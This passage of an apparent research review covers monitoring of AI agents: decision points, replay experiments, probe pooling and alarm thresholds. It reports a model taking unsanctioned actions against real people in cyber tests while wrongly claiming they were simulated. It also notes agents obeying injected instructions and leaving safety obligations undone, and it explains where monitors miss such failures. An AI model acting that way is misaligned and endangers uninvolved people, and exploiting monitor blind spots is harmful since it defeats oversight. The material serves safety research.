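Editing activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning did much less. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing the entire state of those 12 tokens with the state from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases, but a readout from the same tokens could predict how decided the model was quite well.

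The text and activation experiments aren't directly comparable, because the transplants could replace hundreds of tokens, while the activation edits covered only 12 and left the earlier reasoning available for the model to read. The information that determines the move may be spread over the whole trace or stored in several copies, as Liang and Pan found in a much smaller model. The text experiments may also exaggerate how easily a decision changes, because the model had to move straight after the edit. Zhou and colleagues' runs nearly always recovered from a misleading hint if they could continue reasoning.

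### Replaying a coding agent

To study choices across an episode, He and colleagues restored their coding agent to earlier steps and let it continue. They checked that the environment could be restored exactly by repeating 100 actions three times each, and got the same results every time.

The researchers tested whether the agent had a real choice by replaying it four to six times from the same history and comparing its next actions. The actions differed at only 5 of the 10 points tested. In one episode they varied at the later points but not at the first, in another only in the middle, and in a third only at the start. Averaging across episodes by position would largely hide these patterns. The sample is tiny, and four to six replays can miss rare alternatives. If the agent has a 20% chance of doing something else, four replays will all show the usual action 41% of the time.

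A different next action may still lead to the same result. He and colleagues therefore estimated the expected outcome $v_t$ after each tested step, where the outcome is the share of the right files that the agent eventually finds. If $v_0$ is the expected outcome before the episode starts and $Y$ is the actual one, the changes add up exactly:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - v_{t-1}) = Y - v_0.$$

A decision point should appear as a large change in $v_t$. The researchers estimated 190 step effects in 38 episodes, using eight replays per point and substituting another action where the agent always did the same thing. Only 5.3% of the effects were statistically significant before correction for the number of tests, about what chance would produce, and none were significant afterward. The variation among replays depended mainly on the task and hardly at all on how far the episode had progressed.

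This is weak evidence against decisive steps. When an all-or-nothing outcome occurs about half the time, a rate estimated from eight replays has a standard error of 0.18. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so even a change of 0.5 would be barely detectable. Bigelow and colleagues used 200 samples per branch to separate real forks in text from noise. The coding agent also succeeded in 94% of all episodes, so there were few failures to trace to any particular step.

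He and colleagues also asked a language model to identify the step most responsible for the outcome. When given the whole episode instead of only the first 60%, the model chose a later step in 59 of 70 cases, and the average shift was 54% of the episode's length. Some of this shift was unavoidable because the model couldn't choose a step missing from its input, and this limit alone would produce a shift of about 20% of the length if steps were chosen at random. The remaining shift suggests that including the episode's ending changes which step looks decisive.

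### When the history and the world disagree

Restoring an agent's text but not its environment can create a situation that no original episode would have reached. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* by changing the history and the environment separately. They froze episodes at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from these points, with the wrong value still in place.

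| History given to the model | Next unfinished entries it got right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, with a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Unedited, with a note giving the error and the right value | 65.8% |
| Edited to show that the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The last two histories contained the same correct value, but one helped and the other did harm. The harm may come partly from agents not returning to an entry that their history shows as finished, but most of the loss came from other entries. The two histories also differed in who supplied the value and whether the error remained visible, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the false statement.

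In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues froze episodes just after an agent had changed a database. They either kept or undid the change, and showed the next model a receipt reporting either success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks the model then completed.

| Receipt | Change present | Change undone |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| Failure | 38.5% | 45.4% |

A success receipt raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points when it was true and lowered it by about 17 when it was false. Averaged over both situations, the receipt appears to lower the rate by only about 3 points. An accurate account of the world mattered more for success than a clean history. Part of the effect may come from the wording, though, because the failure receipt also included a statement that no data had changed.

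A false failure receipt could also lead the agent to repeat an action that had already succeeded. When the original action had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. If the row were a payment, the agent might pay twice.

Such mismatches also arise without editing. Agents declared 1,074 tasks finished in the episodes from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew the planning errors. In 393 of these tasks, the environment contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as entered.

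A valid restart therefore has to restore the environment as well as the context. Once an agent has made a real payment or sent a message that someone has read, researchers can do this only in a simulated copy of the environment.

### Replays of a real incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to use simulated copies after an incident of this kind. AISI (2026) reports that during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions against real, uninvolved people, although no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for its general-release models were off.

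In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran the model in simulated copies of the original test and asked it what the test allowed. As in the incident, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

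Asking the model directly in a separate branch can also give a different answer from the run itself. A monitor that asked the model whether an action was harmful could get the right answer and still fail to predict what the model would do. The model's written reasons are poor evidence of how it made the choice. In a similar case, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered a model into calling a tool, and the model then invented facts in its reasoning to justify the call.

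The people in the replays really were simulated. This limitation is unavoidable, and a model that noticed it might behave differently than it would if it could harm someone. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They are concerned mainly because the model used invalid arguments to conclude that the people were simulated, and did so in the original incident too, when the people were real.

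The rate of nine in 43, or 21%, doesn't show when the harmful runs diverged from the others. Every run might have had roughly a one-in-five chance of an unsanctioned action until just before one happened, which would leave a monitor little time to respond. Or the nine runs might have become almost certain to go wrong many steps earlier. Restarting simulated copies from successive steps of those nine runs would help distinguish these cases.

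## Should monitors average, take the peak, or watch decision points?

If each of the nine harmful runs in AISI's test turned at a single step, a monitor that averaged over the whole run could dilute the warning, while one that examined that step closely might catch it in time. The case for watching decision points depends on four premises:

- The outcome becomes settled in a few steps.
- The warning signal is stronger at those steps than elsewhere.
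- A monitor can find those steps during the run.
- Acting at those steps changes the outcome.

Each premise holds in some experiments and fails in others. The evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments below first located decision points by restarting runs and then tested a monitor that watches those points.

### Failures with no decisive step

Abrupt changes do occur, but *Blink of an eye*, using restarts, found large jumps in fewer than half of each model's maths solutions. In other runs, the outcome may be settled before the part a monitor watches. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, forced early answers from a language model trained to forecast world events. They concluded that its forecasts were largely fixed before it began to reason, which would leave no decision point in the trace to watch.

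Omissions are a bigger problem for the first premise. Suppose a coding agent copies a secret key into a file to run a test and never deletes the file. Every action may have been allowed, and the agent may never have chosen to leave the key behind. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, use the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a required safety action that the agent never takes. Among the runs they studied, all of which had produced working software, 57% of those with GLM-5.3 contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 46% and 34%. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a monitor that checked only for bad actions would probably miss many unsafe runs.

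Omissions are also hard to detect afterwards. Feng and colleagues gave 14 existing models complete runs with missing actions that human experts had checked, and the best model found 49% of the missing actions. Five models found an average of 43% when at most four actions followed the first obligation, but only 25% when more than sixteen did. The number of obligations could explain some of this decline, since models also found a smaller share in runs with more obligations.

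Omissions have one natural checkpoint, the moment when the agent tries to stop. On 186 coding tasks, Feng and colleagues had a guard model list the missing actions at that moment and gave the list to the agent. With a guard model they had trained for this purpose, the share of tasks completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. A program can easily detect when the agent tries to stop, but the agent may not have decided anything at that moment.

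Slow drift is difficult for a different reason, because each step can look normal given the one before. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitors agents from outside, using the text, uncertainty and tool records of each step. The monitor adds up small deviations with a method called CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa).$$

$z_t$ measures how unusual step $t$ is compared with healthy runs, and $\kappa$ is an allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing is wrong. Suppose $z_t$ has a standard deviation of 1, drift raises its mean from 0 to 0.5, $\kappa$ is 0.25 and the alarm goes off at $S_t = 8$. The monitor detects the drift after about 30 steps on average, with a false alarm roughly once in 700 healthy steps. A threshold on single steps with the same false-alarm rate would take about 160 steps to detect the same drift. In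 tests with real agents, Dubey's monitor caught 66% to 86% of deliberately introduced goal drift in four of five data sets.

However, accumulation takes time. In a separate collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of first going wrong, and the monitor detected none of those. A method suited to slow drift can therefore be useless against sudden failures, even though it checks every step.

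### Four ways to combine scores

A monitor that scores every token has to combine the scores into one number before it can raise an alarm. If $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and there are $n$ tokens, the simplest choices are the mean and the maximum:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_t\, s_t.$$

A rolling mean averages over a short window of $w$ tokens, and the monitor keeps the highest of these averages:

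$$\max_t\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j.$$

This smooths out noise in single tokens without diluting a short passage across the whole text. Attention pooling instead learns how much weight each token should get:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_{j} e^{a_j}}.$$

The importance $a_t$ comes from the token's activations, and the weights $\alpha_t$ always add up to 1. Attention pooling is therefore still an average, and it can fail when the text becomes much longer. Suppose the only token that matters has an importance 10 higher than every other token's. It gets 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 2.4% in a text of 900,000.

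### Attacks hidden in very long prompts

Google DeepMind ran into this problem with its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. In the long-context tests, they surrounded a request with enough code to bring the prompt close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

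| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum of attention-weighted rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of several maxima | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The last two probes learn several scores for each token, take each score's maximum over the text and add up the maxima. Kramár and colleagues describe attention weighting as prone to false alarms on long inputs, but its main failure in this test was missing attacks. Taking maxima fixed that, but some versions raised more false alarms.

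Those false alarms are not surprising, because longer texts contain more chances for a high score. In normally distributed noise, the typical maximum over a million tokens is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, nearly twice the typical maximum over 100 tokens. The researchers had set the thresholds on other data without long prompts, so some were probably too low for a maximum over so many tokens. The rolling mean worked well partly because a single noisy token has less influence on an average over ten tokens.

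Weighted averages do not necessarily fail. The attention probe that had also trained on long prompts missed few attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. The rolling-mean probe had nearly the same error rates without that expense, and similar probes now monitor Gemini in public use.

This is good evidence that a maximum can find a short, strong signal in a long text. It is weaker evidence for watching decision points, because the harmful request came from the user and was not a choice the model made.

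### When the maximum does worse

Maximum pooling did worse than the alternatives in every comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026). The paper used probes to detect true answers and positive reviews in three language models, for six cases in total. Probes that read only the last token had AUCs of 0.957 to 0.983. Taking the maximum over tokens lowered the AUC by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six cases. Taking the mean was slightly worse than using the last token for truthfulness and slightly better for sentiment, though the sentiment gains were not significant after correction.

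Part of this result comes from how Sadeghi and Becker trained the probes. They learned the direction from last tokens, then applied it to every token when they took the maximum. Activations in the middle of a text may differ from those at its end in ways unrelated to truth or sentiment, and a maximum picks out the most extreme activation. They acknowledge that a probe trained on all the tokens might do better.

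In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) pooled activations before training probes on them. Their best probe for environmental topics in company reports used the last token, while the best ones for social and governance topics used the maximum across tokens. The texts were single sentences, so dilution from averaging and extreme values from searching many tokens mattered little.

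Where the evidence appears explains many of these differences. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tests probes for recognising conversations with serious consequences and for detecting sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. On new conversations, a mean-pooled probe recognised high stakes with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the last-token probes. Whether a situation is serious can depend on many parts of a conversation. For sycophancy, a last-token probe was best at 0.88. The replies in that test followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so the mean combined one informative word with many uninformative ones.

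That result supports the second premise in the case of sycophancy, but the experimenters built the data so that the difference came at the end. Someone monitoring ordinary conversations wouldn't know in advance where to look.

Sarfati and colleagues argue for pooling even when each token's activation already contains information about earlier tokens. They reason that this information is compressed, so combining positions can recover a signal that no single position retains. They use this argument to justify their design but don't test it separately. The argument fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that attention probes could predict a reasoning model's answer where single-token probes mostly failed.

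One of their methods, covariance pooling, uses information that even a mean over all the tokens discards:

$$\frac{1}{n}(XL)^\top(XR).$$

Each row of $X$ contains one token's activations, and the learned matrices $L$ and $R$ reduce them to a few features. The product of each pair of features is then averaged over the tokens. Suppose two features are each 1 at half the tokens and 0 at the others. Each has a mean of 0.5 whether they are active together or alternate, but their average product is 0.5 if they are active together and 0 if they alternate. A monitor could use this to detect a pattern spread over a whole text, even if no single token is decisive.

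Learning which tokens to weight doesn't always help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, a 2026 study of monitors that transfer between models, found that attention pooling was consistently worse than the mean, especially on long replies. Giving the rarer class more weight in training narrowed the gap on long replies but did not close it. An attention probe has to learn both what a warning looks like and which tokens contain one, and this is hard with few examples.

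### What watching every step costs

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless step has a 0.1% chance of triggering one and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

Steps in a real run are usually correlated. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits on the share of harmless runs a monitor will interrupt, and these hold for any kind of dependence between steps. In this case, the limits are 0.1% and 100%, so the false-alarm rate per step is a poor guide to that share.

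The remedy is a higher threshold, and for simple noise we can calculate how much it reduces detection. Suppose scores on harmless steps are independent and normally distributed, a decisive step raises the score by four standard deviations, and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of runs.

| Steps watched | Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
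| All 1,000 | 4.3 | 40% |
| Ten that include the decisive step | 3.1 | 82% |

Watching ten steps doubles the detection rate if those steps include the decisive one. If they include it only half the time, the advantage disappears. The value of watching decision points therefore depends heavily on how well a program can find them during the run.

A single threshold can account for a monitor's repeated checks if the operator sets it using whole runs. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a separate model scored each step of a maths solution, and the first score below a threshold triggered an alarm. The researchers chose the threshold to limit the share of correct solutions that would trigger an alarm at any step. Alarms for wrong solutions came about halfway through on average. More complex tests that combined evidence from successive steps caught more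 wrong solutions, but much later.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the monitor caught over 90% of the wrong solutions from the small model Mistral-7B. It caught only about half when the score was instead the lowest token probability in each step, which takes almost no extra computation.

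Gao came close to testing a monitor at a natural decision point. An agent had just read a tool result in which an attacker had hidden an instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would obey it. A probe on the mean activation of the agent's input at that moment had an AUC of 0.92. The agent attempted each task ten times, and Gao set the threshold so that 5% of tasks had a false alarm. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent had obeyed at least once.

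A probe on the last token detected only 2 of the 38, so averaging over tokens doesn't explain this failure. With a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, the last-token probe detected 20 but raised false alarms on 14 of 75 tasks (19%), so the test tasks evidently differed from those used to set the threshold. The AUC, which averages over all possible thresholds, showed little sign of either problem.

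Setting a strict threshold also takes many harmless runs. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent examples to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 examples. An operator who wanted a separate threshold for each kind of decision point would need that many examples of each kind.

### Which step to act on

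Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of helping an agent at each step in *From Uncertainty to Action*, using 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The agents controlled apps by writing code, carried out household tasks in a text game, or bought products in a simulated shop. For each step except the last, the researchers replayed the run to that point, offered one piece of help and let the agent finish.

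They compared four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect on the goal, comments from a critic, an action written by a stronger model, and advice based on notes about past failures. In all, they collected about 82,000 continuations. The effect of help $m$ at step $t$ of run $\tau$ is

$$\Delta_m(\tau,t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau),$$

where $S$ is the final score and $\tau^{m,t}$ is the run with help added after step $t$.

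Uncertainty was not a reliable way to find the useful steps. In the app tasks, a classifier based on 14 uncertainty measures identified failing runs with an AUC of up to 0.73, but within each failed run, a step's uncertainty was almost unrelated to its benefit. For advice based on past failures, the best measure was the model's own estimate of whether its step was correct, and its median rank correlation with the benefit was only +0.15. For every measure, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs. Still, choosing steps by the best measure found the most useful step more often than chance.

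Noise in the outcomes may explain some of this weakness. The total is about 11 continuations for each run and kind of help, so each step probably had only one. Outcomes that noisy would push even a good measure's correlation towards zero. Repeating the continuations for a smaller set of runs would show how much of the weakness comes from noise.

Finding the agent's mistake doesn't solve the problem either. In the runs that help could rescue, a judge usually placed the first error in the last third, while help was most useful in the middle. Mistakes are also hard to locate afterward, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, a 2026 study of failed runs, shows. On one benchmark, its basic method identified the right step 39% of the time when it averaged activations over each step's tokens and 29% when it used only the last token. An extra scoring stage raised the 39% figure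 to 48%. Averaging within each step helped here, but the method still compared steps instead of averaging over the whole run.

Help at the wrong time can also do harm. On app tasks that the agents had originally completed, help at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this drop would occur without any help, because a run with a perfect score can only match it or do worse when repeated.

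Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict the benefit of help from all 14 measures and the step number. It intervened only when the predicted benefit passed a threshold chosen to limit how many successful runs it disturbed. Compared with no intervention, it raised scores in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by an average of 7.8 points out of 100. It beat five simpler monitors in 11 of the 12, and in 10 after the researchers accounted for the effect of rerunning by itself.

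This is good evidence that acting at selected steps can change outcomes. It doesn't show that the selected steps were decision points, since the researchers did not measure when each run became committed to an outcome. The best time to help may be shortly before a commitment, while the outcome is still open and there is little to detect. If so, a monitor that acts only on the clearest signal could act too late.

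### Cheap checks and close examination

A monitor can watch everything and also examine a few cases closely. Kramár and colleagues did this with a cascade, in which a probe scored every prompt and a language model examined only those with intermediate scores. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When the cascade sent about 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its estimated error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Another version had a slightly lower estimated error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

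The weakness of a cascade is that cases with confidently low scores never reach the second stage, so a better language model there can't catch an attack the probe has missed in this way. Running several copies of an agent can also show where a closer look may be worthwhile, as Mehta and Datta found with three runs, but three runs triple the computation for the task.

Dubey compared a lightweight monitor that checks an agent at every step with a language-model judge. The monitor took less than a millisecond per step, including data collection. On a set of 161 prompts, the judge detected 55% of the problems, with false alarms on 5% of the healthy cases. It caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases where the agent's information had been corrupted, all of which the monitor caught. If the judge had examined only what the monitor flagged, any goal drift the monitor missed would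 have gone undetected. Some close checks therefore need to run regardless of the monitor's score, for example at random or whenever an agent tries to finish.

Simple checks can sometimes replace both. Dubey wrote a program that recalculated an agent's final total from the tool results it had received. The program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% with false alarms in 17%. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. This works only for tasks where a program can calculate the right answer or list the required steps.

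When a check failed, Dubey returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue from there. This repaired 45% of failures, compared with 16% for trying again, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. The program chose the restart point by a fixed rule, without estimating when the agent had gone wrong. Restarting there is possible because gathering facts usually changes nothing outside the agent. The check has to come before an irreversible payment, even if the agent decided on the payment many steps earlier.
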